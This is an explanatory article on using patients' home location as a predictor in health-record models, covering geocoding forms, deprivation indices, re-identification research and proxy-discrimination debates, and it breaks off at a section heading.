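# Patients' home location as a predictor in health records: re-identification and proxy discrimination

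## From a home address to a model input

Hospitals and clinics usually keep a patient's home address in the electronic health record so that they can send letters and bills. Researchers and health systems also convert the address into map coordinates, postal codes, census areas or neighbourhood deprivation scores, and some use the result in models that predict which patients will fall ill, incur high costs or miss an appointment.

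Using a patient's home location as a predictor draws two objections. The location can identify the patient even after the name has been removed from the record. And because people of different races and incomes often live in different neighbourhoods, a model that receives location can sort patients by race or income even when neither is an input. The strength of each objection depends heavily on the form the location takes.

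### One address, several forms

Ellen Marsh, an invented patient, is 58, has diabetes and rents an apartment in Chicago. Her record holds a street address, which she shares with very few people because the average household has 2.53 members, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States* profile. A model can do little with the address as text, because 410 Elm Street and 412 Elm Street are two different strings, with nothing to show that they are next door. The address may also be wrong. *Application of Spatial Analysis on Electronic Health Records to Characterize Patient Phenotypes* (Mollalo, 2024), a systematic review of US research, lists formatting errors, missing parts and outdated entries as common problems. About one American in eight lived somewhere else a year ago, so some entries go out of date quickly.

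Geocoding converts the address into latitude and longitude. Five decimal places fix a point to within about a metre, and the hospital can now measure how far Marsh lives from the clinic or from a busy road. The conversion drops her apartment number, so everyone in the building has the same point; that might mean two people in a detached house or several hundred in a tower. It hides very little, because reverse geocoding, the same operation run backwards, recovers the street address. (A hospital that relies on an online geocoding service also has to send patients' addresses to an outside company.)

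Marsh's five-digit ZIP code needs no geocoding because it is already part of her address, but with the ZIP code alone, the hospital can no longer tell which end of the district she lives in. In 2020 the U.S. Census Bureau counted 33,642 ZIP areas for 331.4 million people, an average of about 9,850 people each. Their populations vary widely, and some codes cover a single institution. The Postal Service assigns ZIP codes to delivery routes rather than areas, so the Census Bureau has to approximate them on a map. The Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* page explains that each inhabited census block, its smallest unit, is given the code that most addresses in the block carry. A patient whose code is in the minority there is therefore counted in the neighbouring code's statistics.

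Once the hospital has coordinates, it can look up Marsh's census tract and block group. The U.S. Census Bureau draws tracts to hold about 4,000 people, and usually between 1,200 and 8,000, according to its *2010 Geographic Terms and Concepts*. It divides tracts into block groups, which it defines as having 600 to 3,000 people. Dividing the 2020 population by the number of units gives averages of about 3,930 people per tract and 1,380 per block group. Both are more precise than a ZIP code and let the hospital use the Bureau's tables on income, schooling and housing. But the hospital loses Marsh's exact position and has to keep track of boundaries that the Bureau revises every ten years.

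The University of California, San Francisco, for example, stores patients' coordinates with tract and block group identifiers from the 2010 and 2020 censuses, according to its *EHR and Geocoded Data*. Access to any of these data requires approval from an ethics board. With that approval, analysts can provide tract identifiers, but anyone who wants block groups or coordinates must first consult the team in charge of the geocoded data.

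The last form, a deprivation index, removes the place altogether. It condenses census measures for an area into one score, which the hospital then assigns to everyone who lives there. Researchers in the United States often use the Area Deprivation Index. *Making Neighborhood-Disadvantage Metrics Accessible* (Kind and Buckingham, 2018) explains that this index combines 17 measures of education, employment, housing quality and poverty, and maps the country in tenths. If Marsh's block group falls in the most deprived tenth, she shares that value with the residents of some 24,000 block groups, around 33 million people. Unlike a tract number, the score describes how deprived her surroundings are, but it does not establish her own circumstances, since a well-paid surgeon on the same block would get the same score.

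The index's maintainers at the University of Wisconsin warn, in the Center for Health Disparities Research's *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*, that it has been validated only for block groups, not for five-digit ZIP codes or tracts. To help users attach the index, Kind and Buckingham published a cross-reference of more than 69 million nine-digit ZIP codes, which works out to about five people per code. Producing the least precise form of Marsh's location therefore requires someone to handle a form nearly as precise as her address.

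Other indices use other ingredients. The Social Vulnerability Index, which two US public health agencies publish to help planners prepare for emergencies, ranks areas on four themes, one of which is racial and ethnic minority status; the CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explain that a rank of 0.85 means 85% of areas are less vulnerable. In Britain the Townsend score adds up four census percentages: unemployed people, overcrowded households, households without a car and households that do not own their home. ReStore's *Townsend Deprivation Index* gives the recipe:

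Townsend score = z(ln(unemployed + 1)) + z(ln(overcrowded + 1)) + z(no car) + z(not owner-occupied)

Here z is an area's value minus the average across all areas, divided by the standard deviation. The logarithms keep a few areas from dominating two of the measures. An area one standard deviation above average on all four terms scores 4, and a negative score indicates relative affluence. UK LLC's *Understanding* (2025) describes a version for the 2021 census that covers 188,879 small areas of England and Wales. There is no agreed standard for area-based measures, and *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* compares eight of them.

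### How a model uses each form

A tree model sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no tests on its inputs. Given raw coordinates, it might test whether the latitude is above 41.80, then whether the longitude is west of −87.65. Each test splits the map along a straight line, so four tests can enclose Marsh's part of the city in a rectangle with its own predicted risk. A random forest averages many such trees. *Gridded Datasets for Japan*, a population-mapping project rather than a clinical one, used latitude and longitude in this way and describes how the repeated splits group observations into spatial clusters. Nobody has to define the neighbourhoods beforehand, but with enough splits a rectangle may contain only a handful of patients. A plain linear regression uses the coordinates poorly because it can only model risk as changing steadily across the map, for example rising from south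 to north.

ZIP codes need different treatment, since 60614 is a label and not a quantity. The usual method is one-hot encoding, a routine step for categories of any kind; *Machine Learning Modeling of Hospital Length of Stay After Breast Cancer Surgery* applied it to clinical ones. Every ZIP code gets its own indicator, which equals 1 for patients who live there and 0 for everyone else. A regression for missed appointments might then look like this:

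log-odds of missing = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × past missed visits + c₁ × [ZIP 1] + c₂ × [ZIP 2] + …

Only one of the c terms applies to Marsh. If it is 0.4, living in that ZIP code multiplies her predicted odds of a no-show by about 1.5, however punctual she has been. A ZIP code with only eight patients in the data also gets a coefficient, which will be mostly noise. When local data are thin, statisticians often smooth the estimates for small areas by pulling them towards the overall average or towards nearby areas. Mollalo found five studies that did something similar.

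An index enters the model as a single input, with one coefficient multiplied by the score, so the model treats Marsh's block the same as a rural block a thousand miles away with the same score. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* used the Social Vulnerability Index of the patient's tract this way, alongside clinical inputs, to predict readmission within 90 days. Some modellers use the components of an index instead of its score. *Identifying Adolescent Depression and Anxiety Through Real-World Data and Social Determinants* gave its model local poverty, income, employment and education as separate inputs, and used the Area Deprivation Index to examine disparities between communities.

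A patient's location can also be used only to look up other data. For a model that predicts whether a patient has dengue, *Integration of population-level data sources into an individual-level clinical prediction model* counted the positive cases from the patient's district in the 30 days before the visit, as a share of all cases from that district over the study period. This input measures recent dengue activity in the district, so the district's name can be left out of the model.

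### What location stands for, and how often researchers use it

Modellers use a patient's latitude as a proxy for information the health record lacks, not as a cause of illness. Facts such as a patient's education are often missing from the record or sit in free-text notes, and *Comparison of predicting cardiovascular disease hospitalization* explains that researchers commonly use the average for the patient's ZIP code instead.

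The studies in Mollalo's review illustrate the range of ways researchers use home location. Some are about physical exposure. One team estimated fine-particle pollution for pregnant women in Southern California and related it to gestational diabetes, and another mapped children's blood lead in Flint, Michigan, before and after the city changed its water source. Others measure distance, for instance from home to the nearest supermarket. A Memphis study overlaid maps of interrupted radiation treatment and household income and found fewer interruptions in richer areas. These uses need different levels of precision. Measuring greenery within 250 metres of a home, as one Pennsylvania study did, requires coordinates or something close to them, but neighbourhood income comes from census tables, so a tract or block group is enough.

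Researchers in the United States routinely map where patients live, but it is still fairly rare for them to analyse the spatial patterns. For the review, Mollalo's team read 375 articles in full and excluded 322 because the researchers had only geocoded addresses or drawn basic maps. They excluded another 15 for other reasons and added 11 from further searching, which left 49 that analysed spatial patterns, 42 of them from 2017 or later. Mollalo suspects that the difficulty of protecting privacy is a large part of why such analysis is rare.

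Those 49 studies mostly describe where disease clusters rather than predict what will happen to one patient. Older evidence suggests that prediction models made modest use of social data. *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models* (Tan, Hatef and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 106 prediction studies based on health records. Only 36 used any social data, and 19 of those used only race or ethnicity. Area measures have since become familiar inputs. A 2026 scoping review of AI for social needs in US health systems, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, found neighbourhood deprivation in 10 of its studies. Commercial models are harder to count because many, as Tan and colleagues note, are proprietary and closed to outside review.

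### The two risks, and the terms for them

Re-identification means working out which real person a nameless record belongs to, and it rarely requires a full address. A quasi-identifier is a fact that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can help do so when combined with others. If Marsh's ZIP code is average, it contains about 4,900 women, whose birth dates are spread over some 29,000 possible days. The chance that any of the others shares her birth date is around 15%, so ZIP code, sex and birth date together probably identify her. Published totals can also reveal information about individual households. The U.S. Census Bureau is concerned about "geographic subtraction", in which someone compares figures for two overlapping areas and attributes the difference to the few homes that lie in only one of them. Researchers who need a map often use geomasking, which moves each patient's point by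 a random distance.

The other risk is proxy discrimination, which is worse treatment of a protected group that results from the use of a proxy. A proxy is an input that carries information about a characteristic the model does not receive. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank whose system has no data on skin colour but identifies a postcode where people tend to default. If most residents of that postcode are of one racial origin, refusing them loans harms that group.

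Proxies vary in strength. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses the term proxy capacity for how well someone could recover the protected characteristic from the input. Suppose 30% of a city's patients are Black, but 90% of those in one ZIP code are. Knowing that a patient lives there makes a guess about their race much more reliable. Sharma argues for looking at the most revealing value rather than the average, because a flexible model can single out one such ZIP code even if all the others reveal almost nothing. Location may also act as a proxy in health data. In the asthma and cytomegalovirus studies that Mollalo reviewed, differences between places often shrank once the researchers adjusted for factors such as race and age, so the maps seem to have partly reflected who lived in each place.

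Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, which US law regards as intentional discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others, whatever the intent. Suppose a clinic double-books patients whom a model expects to miss their appointments, so that they wait longer when they do turn up. If the clinic chose certain ZIP codes because Black patients live there, that would be disparate treatment. If it used every input that predicted absence, and Black patients ended up double-booked more often, that would be disparate impact. Sharma, who writes about lending, also counts decisions based on proxies as disparate treatment, so the boundary between the two depends on which definition is used.

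Whether location is worth either risk depends partly on whether it improves predictions, which can be judged by ranking accuracy and calibration. Ranking accuracy is how well a model puts patients in order of risk. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Machine Learning Prediction of Discharge Destination in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* reports an AUC of 0.775 for predicting who goes home from hospital, so the model orders such a pair correctly about 78 times in 100. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted readmission risk of 20% are readmitted. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly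 calibrated. For example, halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model would make the predicted risks too low without changing the ranking.

A model can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups. Suppose it gives 200 patients a 20% risk and 40 of them return to hospital, exactly as predicted, but 30 of those come from the 100 patients in poor neighbourhoods and 10 from the 100 in rich ones. The score is then too low for patients in poor neighbourhoods and too high for those in rich ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that judges who use such scores would have to read the same "high risk" differently for black and white defendants. A nurse deciding whom to telephone after discharge would have the same problem with patients from rich and poor neighbourhoods.

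## Four views on using patients' home location

A hospital whose readmission score underestimates risk for patients from poor neighbourhoods has four options. It could remove Ellen Marsh's location from the model, or add more information about her neighbourhood to correct the underestimate. It could also keep her location but blur or adjust it, or leave the inputs alone and check which patients get a nurse's call. Clinicians and researchers have argued for each option, and some have argued for more than one, because the best choice depends partly on how the hospital uses the score.

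### Leave location out

Analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital built a model to identify patients likely to be discharged early, so that a case manager could clear away anything that might delay them. The first version used clinical data, and adding the patient's ZIP code made it more accurate. But patients from poor or mostly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so case managers using the improved model would have helped patients who were mostly white, better educated and better off. Marshall Chin, a professor of healthcare ethics there, describes the case in the university's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* and says the people who lost out "really should be the ones that receive more help".

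The ZIP code correctly predicted that patients from those neighbourhoods would stay longer, and the hospital would have used that prediction as a reason to help them less. A more accurate model would only have made it do so more consistently. *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting* describes a similar worry that social and demographic inputs may amplify inequities instead of adjusting for them. In Massachusetts, COVID-19 cases were highly associated with Hispanic ethnicity, but similarly with immigrant status, household size and the share of food-service workers. When a machine-learning model receives all of these inputs, it is hard to tell which one it relies on. The paper does not reject such inputs, because they can also improve accuracy.

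The privacy argument is simpler, since nobody can leak a location that the hospital never attached to the data. An outsider who had only Marsh's sex and birth date would find about 5,700 possible matches nationwide, but far fewer if they knew the records came from one Chicago hospital.

Chin does not call for a ban on using home location. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, came closer to removing such information entirely when it rebuilt a model that predicts missed appointments, supplied by the records company Epic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* lists ethnicity, financial class and body mass index among the original model's inputs, but not home location. The team removed all personal information, then decided this was not enough because the new version still used past missed appointments,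 which a patient may have missed because they could not take time off work. Removing ZIP codes could fail in the same way if the remaining inputs reflect the same circumstances.

### Put it in

Physicians almost always know a patient's blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and temperature, but they often know little about the patient's neighbourhood. In *Community vital signs*, Bazemore, Cottrell and colleagues (2016) proposed adding information about the neighbourhood to the health record. A community vital sign is a measure of the area where a patient lives, such as its poverty level or access to healthy food, which the clinician would see alongside the usual readings.

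The Robert Graham Center's *The next step for truly comprehensive care* (2015), a press release from the policy research unit that Andrew Bazemore directed, describes software that geocodes a patient's address and matches the point to a databank of more than 10,000 local measures. A practice can choose from 200 of them. Bazemore gives two examples of how the data could be used. A practice might find all its patients who live among many fast-food restaurants and send them recipes and directions to fresh produce. Or a care team might learn of contamination from federal water data and tell patients in the affected area to boil their water. The first example assumes more than the second, because living near fast-food restaurants doesn't establish what anyone eats, whereas contaminated water reaches a household whatever its income.

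In 2014, the Institute of Medicine and the National Quality Forum mainly recommended asking patients about their circumstances directly. In *Community Vital Signs*, a companion article by four of the same researchers, Hughes, Phillips and colleagues (2016) reply that this would burden practices, produce patchy answers in varying formats and take years, whereas area data already exist and a practice can attach them now. "We have long known that place matters to personal and population health," they write. They describe a Chicago project, HealtheRx, that gives patients a map after each visit showing local services matched to their address and diagnoses. They also suggest mapping "cold spots", where few services exist.

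The proposal includes only modest claims about prediction. Bazemore calls adding the data to the record "only a first step"; the measures that best predict health still have to be chosen. Hughes and colleagues don't want neighbourhood data to replace facts about the individual, and they want clinicians to use their judgement to weigh the two until research provides a better method.

Cardiologists have made the stronger claim that leaving deprivation out of risk scores does harm. Tunstall-Pedoe and Woodward (2005), in *By neglecting deprivation, cardiovascular risk scoring will exacerbate social gradients in disease*, followed some 13,000 Scots aged 30 to 74 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. They compared participants' coronary risk over ten years with the risk predicted by the Framingham score, a standard formula based on factors such as age, blood pressure and smoking. The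 fifth of participants living in the most deprived areas had 2.57 times the risk of the fifth living in the least deprived, whereas the formula predicted a ratio of 1.36. They concluded that such scores "foster relative undertreatment of the socially deprived."

The formula underestimated deprived patients' risk only relative to that of better-off patients, because it predicted too much disease in every fifth. Given those two ratios, it must have overstated the risk of the least deprived by at least 89% (2.57 ÷ 1.36 = 1.89). Doctors who treated everyone above a fixed predicted risk would therefore have overtreated the well-off most, and if money was short, deprived patients would have been given too low a priority. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* (Kimenai and Shah, 2024) reports that two newer scores that omit deprivation do predict too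 little risk for deprived patients, while a Scottish score that includes it performed well in every group.

Area measures also appeal to people who want race out of medical formulas. A federal agency quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* suggested that neighbourhood indicators may better capture whatever part of "race" is social and economic. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart risk replaced race with other measures, including social deprivation.

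*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* rejects home location as a substitute for race. PREVENT's optional deprivation score depends on the patient's ZIP code, which invites the ecological fallacy, the mistake of reading an area's average as a fact about one resident. In the study, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, and the researchers kept race in their full model.

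Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms*, recommend that modellers consider deprivation indices, partly because a model that accounts for social conditions may transfer better to a hospital with a different mix of patients. They illustrate the choice with a formula for predicting kidney failure, and one index they propose for it measures racial and economic segregation together:

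ICE = (affluent white residents − low-income non-white residents) ÷ all residents

An area of 1,000 people with 300 in the first group and 100 in the second scores 0.2. The researchers include this index because most others ignore structural racism, which has a large effect on health. Anyone who fears that the model will bring segregation into care would want to exclude this information. Foryciarz and colleagues recognise the danger, and in their checklist they ask modellers whether including social measures would "reinforce an unjust equilibrium", as it would have in the Chicago model.

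### Change its form

Keeping addresses inside the hospital answers part of the privacy objection. *Compliance considerations in the geoenrichment of an EHR data warehouse* describes how a university did this for 554,562 patients. Staff loaded the addresses onto a local mapping server with coded patient numbers in place of names. The server geocoded each address and gave it a random code, and staff exported only that code and the census tract. *A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing of social determinants* explains that studies across several hospitals need something similar because a patient's address counts as protected health information, and arranging to share it securely takes a lot of money and labour.

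A hospital can sometimes keep full precision too. *High‐Resolution Housing Data for Primary Prevention* describes a method that uses year of construction and the poverty of the area to identify homes likely to contain lead paint. A clinic can run it on its own address list "without transmitting resident information". Earlier work had found that area maps rank historically neglected neighbourhoods lower than their measured lead burden warrants, and that the share of Black residents was the strongest predictor of this error. The paper acknowledges that its method does not correct for it.

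Hiding a patient's identity does not necessarily hide the patient's race. A deprivation score makes Marsh hard to identify, but it still shows that she lives in a poor area. Other researchers therefore adjust the model or its data to narrow the gap between racial groups. *Developing A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score (iPsRS)* (2023) tested several adjustments on a model that uses social factors to predict hospital admission among people with type 2 diabetes. One lowered the AUC only from 0.722 to 0.710, but another lowered it to 0.550, barely better than chance.

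This kind of compromise is attractive when it loses little useful information. How much it loses depends on what the location is for, since a census tract is enough for neighbourhood income but not for the greenery around a home.

### Judge the results

A hospital that deletes location also loses a way to notice that its model works poorly for patients from particular neighbourhoods. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, criticise research on fair algorithms for routinely leaving location out. Adult, a standard dataset for testing such algorithms, contains no addresses, and researchers often discard location even when they have it. They then look for unfairness only between groups such as races or sexes, although two Black women may live in very different conditions, and neighbours of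 different races may breathe the same polluted air.

Tang and colleagues treat a ZIP code as only a label for conditions such as school funding or air quality. "One cannot improve a zip code," they write, but one can improve the school funding or air quality there. They want researchers to measure those conditions and audit for them before attempting any repair.

They model college admissions with a rich and a poor region to show how a repair based on race alone can backfire. Minority applicants live disproportionately in the poor region, and preparation depends on region, not race. In this model, a bonus for race alone tends to favour minority applicants from the rich region, who are better prepared, and does nothing for non-minority applicants from the poor region. The result depends largely on the model's assumptions, which rule out any disadvantage that follows race within a region.

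Chin's remedies also concern results. The Chicago hospital could change the threshold for getting a case manager so that different groups receive equal resources. It should then monitor the results in practice and ask staff and patients whether they see problems. On this view, the ZIP code might stay in the model as long as help reached the patients who should get it. The hospital would still need to check the results if it removed the ZIP code.

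Auditors still have to decide what counts as fair. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* calls an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (2023) instead compared false-positive rates among intensive-care patients, meaning the share of patients without the outcome who were flagged as high-risk. It compared these rates by race, age and gender, and by quartile of five social measures, which gave a more detailed picture.

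The two tests can disagree. Suppose a hospital flags 60 of 100 patients from a poor district and 10 of 100 from a rich one. In both districts, half the flagged patients and a tenth of the others return to hospital, so a flag indicates the same risk in each. Yet among patients who don't return, the hospital has flagged 30 of 66 in the poor district (45%) and 5 of 86 in the rich one (6%). Whether patients in the poor district have grounds for complaint depends on what the hospital does after flagging them. If it makes a helpful phone call, they have little to complain about.

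### The same score, used to help or to withhold

An assistive use of a score gives a patient something extra, such as a call, a lift or an offer of screening, while a restrictive use takes something away or makes it harder to get. A clinic that predicts missed appointments could double-book the patients most likely to miss them, or it could help those patients to come. The team in San Francisco chose to use its predictions only for steps that benefited patients, and missed appointments across 12 clinics fell by an average of 9% from the year before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

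The distinction matters because area data are often wrong about individuals. The well-paid surgeon on Marsh's block has the same deprivation score as Marsh. If the hospital uses the score to offer transport, the surgeon declines and the hospital has wasted a phone call. If it uses the score to double-book appointments, both may wait an hour for a doctor, even though Marsh has never missed a visit. A high score for a whole district could bring in a mobile clinic, or a provider could conclude from it that patients there are too unreliable to be worth serving.

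But help is scarce, and giving it to one patient can mean withholding it from another. The case managers in Chicago were there to help, but using the model would have left the patients who needed them most with less support. Anyone judging an assistive use therefore has to consider which patients would go without help.

Ryan Bosch, a physician and health-technology executive, argues in *How community data can guide care without labeling patients* (2026) that neighbourhood data should show where to offer help, and that staff should then confirm what each person needs and wants. If many patients in one neighbourhood miss appointments, the health system has reason to look into transport, but staff can learn why a particular patient didn't come only by talking to them. For housing, a team would identify a group that may benefit, ask which members need assistance and, with their consent, connect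 them with a housing partner. A case manager would follow up, and the team would later check whether their housing and care had improved. "A risk score should prompt an offer of help," Bosch writes, warning that using it to deny care can deepen the disadvantage.

Bosch has a business interest in the use of social risk data. Acentra Health, which sells technology and services to government health agencies, appointed him an executive vice president and described him as a co-founder of Socially Determined, which analyses social risk (Acentra Health, 2024). WashingtonExec (2025) reported that Acentra would build nationwide social risk data into its products through a partnership with that firm. Acentra therefore stands to gain if agencies decide such data are worth buying.

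Independent evidence supports the advice to confirm need. *Evaluating the Use of Zip Codes as a Proxy for Socioeconomic Status* compared the home values of one centre's joint-replacement patients with the averages for their ZIP codes. The averages explained only about a fifth of the variation between patients. *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data* found that a tract's deprivation score did not always identify patients with social risks, although it described appropriately targeted area data as having "enormous value". Confirming need spares well-off patients in poor districts an unwanted service, but it doesn't help poor patients in rich districts who may never be contacted.

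### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, the last of them about law:

1. How easily can an outsider identify a patient from a ZIP code, a tract or a blurred point? The privacy case for removing location depends on the answer.
2. What do safeguards cost in money, labour and lost detail? If they are cheap and they work, a hospital has less reason to give up location altogether.
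3. Does location improve predictions once a model has the clinical record? The Scottish heart studies suggest that it can, but a hospital that gains nothing from location has no reason to accept the risks.
4. How much does location reveal about race and income, and would removing or adjusting it help if other inputs reveal the same things?
5. Which patients get more care when a hospital uses location, and which get less? People who would judge a model by its results need an audit that can detect this.
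6. Does discrimination law look at what a hospital intended or at what its model did, and does it treat an offer of help differently from a refusal of service?

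## How a location identifies a patient

Linkage means matching a record that has no name to a list that has names, using facts that appear in both. Suppose Ellen Marsh's hospital releases a file of diagnoses that omits names and street addresses but includes each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. A voter list may hold the same three facts beside each voter's name. If a record in the hospital's file shows diabetes, and Marsh is the only person on the voter list who matches its ZIP code, birth date and sex, the record is very probably hers.

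Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which covered 54,805 people, for twenty dollars. At the time, 44 states required hospitals to report data on their patients, and many of those states gave copies to researchers, sold them to companies or made versions public. Sweeney's best-known match was William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, report that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to find Weld's record in a file on 135,000 patients from the state's Group Insurance Commission.

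Sweeney's team later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who share their DNA and health information for research. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 volunteers examined had given all three facts. The team named 241 of them (42%), and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* gives the accuracy as 84–97%; the lower figure probably excludes nickname matches. Some of the volunteers the team could not name may have shared their combination with someone else, and others may have been missing from the lists.

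### How many people share a combination

Two sexes, 80 birth years and 365 days make 58,400 possible combinations. If people were spread evenly over them, a census tract of 4,000 people would hold about 0.07 people per combination and a ZIP code of 30,000 about 0.5. Most combinations would be empty, and anyone who did have a given combination would usually be alone in it. For Marsh, the chance that nobody else in an area of N people shares hers is

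(1 − 1/58,400)^(N − 1)

With only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations. An area of 20,000 people, the population threshold in the US health privacy law HIPAA, therefore has about 125 people per combination. The table shows the same calculation for the areas that hospitals use.

| Area | People | People per combination, full birth date | Chance of being the only one | People per combination, birth year only |
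|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average block group | 1,380 | 0.02 | 98% | 9 |
| Census tract | 4,000 | 0.07 | 93% | 25 |
| Average ZIP code | 9,850 | 0.17 | 84% | 62 |
| Area at the HIPAA threshold | 20,000 | 0.34 | 71% | 125 |
| Large ZIP code | 30,000 | 0.51 | 60% | 188 |

The even spread is a simplification, because some ZIP codes have far more people of a given age than others. In the 2000 census, a 19-year-old woman in College Station, Texas, a university town, shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others. Birthdays fall fairly evenly over the year, so even her full birth date would have left her in a group of about ten. Sweeney found that one ZIP code in central Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. If Marsh had lived there at 58, her age and ZIP code would have been almost enough to identify her. Race can narrow the group just as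 much, since another Illinois ZIP code had only two Black women.

Two national estimates based on census data differ widely. Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, sex and birth date probably single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the figure fell to 53%, and with the county, to 18%. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

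Golle could not fully explain the gap but suspected that the data contributed to it. The main tables of the 1990 census could not be searched by ZIP code, and the smaller sample that could be searched grouped ages in five-year bands. Sweeney's method probably explains more of the gap. Sweeney divided each ZIP code's residents into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of sex and date of birth. For people aged 19 to 24, for instance, there are 4,380 combinations (2 sexes × 6 years × 365 days). Sweeney counted everyone of that age in a ZIP code as likely to be unique if there were 4,380 or fewer of them, and no one if there were more.

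But a group of exactly 4,380 people would not fill its 4,380 combinations neatly. Some combinations would have two or three people and others nobody, and only about 37% of the group would be alone in theirs. Golle allowed for this. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, the expected number who have a birthday to themselves is

n × (364/365)^(n − 1)

For 200 people that is about 116, or 58%. The difference is large in populous ZIP codes. One in New York had 37,077 residents, spread evenly enough across the age groups that Sweeney counted them all as likely to be unique. Under Golle's formula, with an even spread, only about half would be. Sweeney's rule can also undercount. At the State University of New York's Stony Brook campus, 4,666 residents were aged 19 to 24, just over the limit, so Sweeney counted none of them, although about a third would have been unique.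 At county level the two errors may roughly cancel, since Golle's 15% is close to Sweeney's 18%.

Golle's 63% is therefore the better figure for ZIP codes. It is lower than the table's 84% for an average ZIP code because populous ZIP codes contain a larger share of Americans.

In the same study, replacing the ZIP code with the county while keeping the full birth date cuts the share of people who are unique from 63% to 15%, and leaves 44% in groups of five or fewer. Keeping the ZIP code but giving only the month and year of birth cuts the unique share to 4.2%, and giving only the year cuts it to 0.2%. With ZIP code, sex and birth year, the typical American under 50 is in a group of about 200, although a tenth are in groups of fewer than 40. The groups are smaller for people over 50 and shrink quickly with age. A hospital that wants to keep ZIP codes in a shared file can therefore remove most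 of this risk by shortening the birth date, provided nothing else in the file narrows down who a patient could be.

### Dots on a published map

A map of patients' homes can identify them even if it doesn't give their birth dates. For their letter *No Place to Hide*, Brownstein, Cassa and Mandl (2006) searched the figure captions of five major medical journals from 1994 to 2005. They found 19 articles with maps that showed patients' addresses as individual dots or symbols, more than 19,000 addresses in all. Five of the articles had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also published the letter.

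The researchers made a map of 550 imaginary patients in Boston instead of trying to reverse those maps, because reversing them could have exposed the patients again and embarrassed particular authors. Using imaginary patients also meant that the researchers knew the true locations. *An unsupervised classification method for inferring original case locations*, a companion paper that Brownstein, Cassa and colleagues published two months later, describes how they made the map. They chose buildings at random from densely and sparsely built parts of the city, plotted each building's centre as a dot and saved the map as an ordinary image.

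They then worked backwards from the image, loading it into mapping software and using county outlines to line it up with a reference map. A program sorted the pixels by colour to separate the dots from the background, and the software calculated the coordinates of each dot's centre. Finally, they compared those coordinates with the outlines of the buildings they had started from. They did this at two resolutions.

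| | 50 dots per inch | 266 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Web page | Minimum for many journals |
| Exact building found | 144 of 550 (26%) | 432 of 550 (79%) |
| Distance from the right building | 28.9 m on average | 14 m at most |
| Buildings where the patient might live | About 8 on average | 11 at most |

The coarser image gave less protection than it seems to. At the map's scale of 1:100,000, each pixel covers about 51 metres of ground, but the average error was only 29 metres. A dot covers several pixels, so software can locate its centre to within less than a pixel's width. Even when the method missed the exact building, it usually found the right block.

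The test favoured an attacker in some ways. The researchers had plotted exact building centres and already knew the map's projection. Real American maps may be harder to reverse, since many geocoding programs estimate a house's position along its street and can be some way off. Maps from countries without good street data may be easier, because researchers there often record homes with satellite positioning, which is more accurate. Finding a building does not always identify a patient. In an apartment building like Marsh's, an attacker would also need the patients' ages or other details from the article.

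Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. Ribeiro, Dias and colleagues (2022), in *Geoprivacy in Neighbourhoods and Health Research*, write as though the method had recovered 79% of the homes on the 19 published maps, but that figure comes from the simulated map. They also cite a survey in which only 28% of 57 studies had used any technique to protect the locations they showed. They point out that a map can do harm even if nobody learns a name, for example by marking the homes of people with HIV or tuberculosis in a small neighbourhood. Geomasking would help, but Cassa, Wieland and Mandl (2008), in *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*, showed that averaging several masked copies of the same data gives an estimate closer to the true address.

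### Addresses sent to a geocoding service

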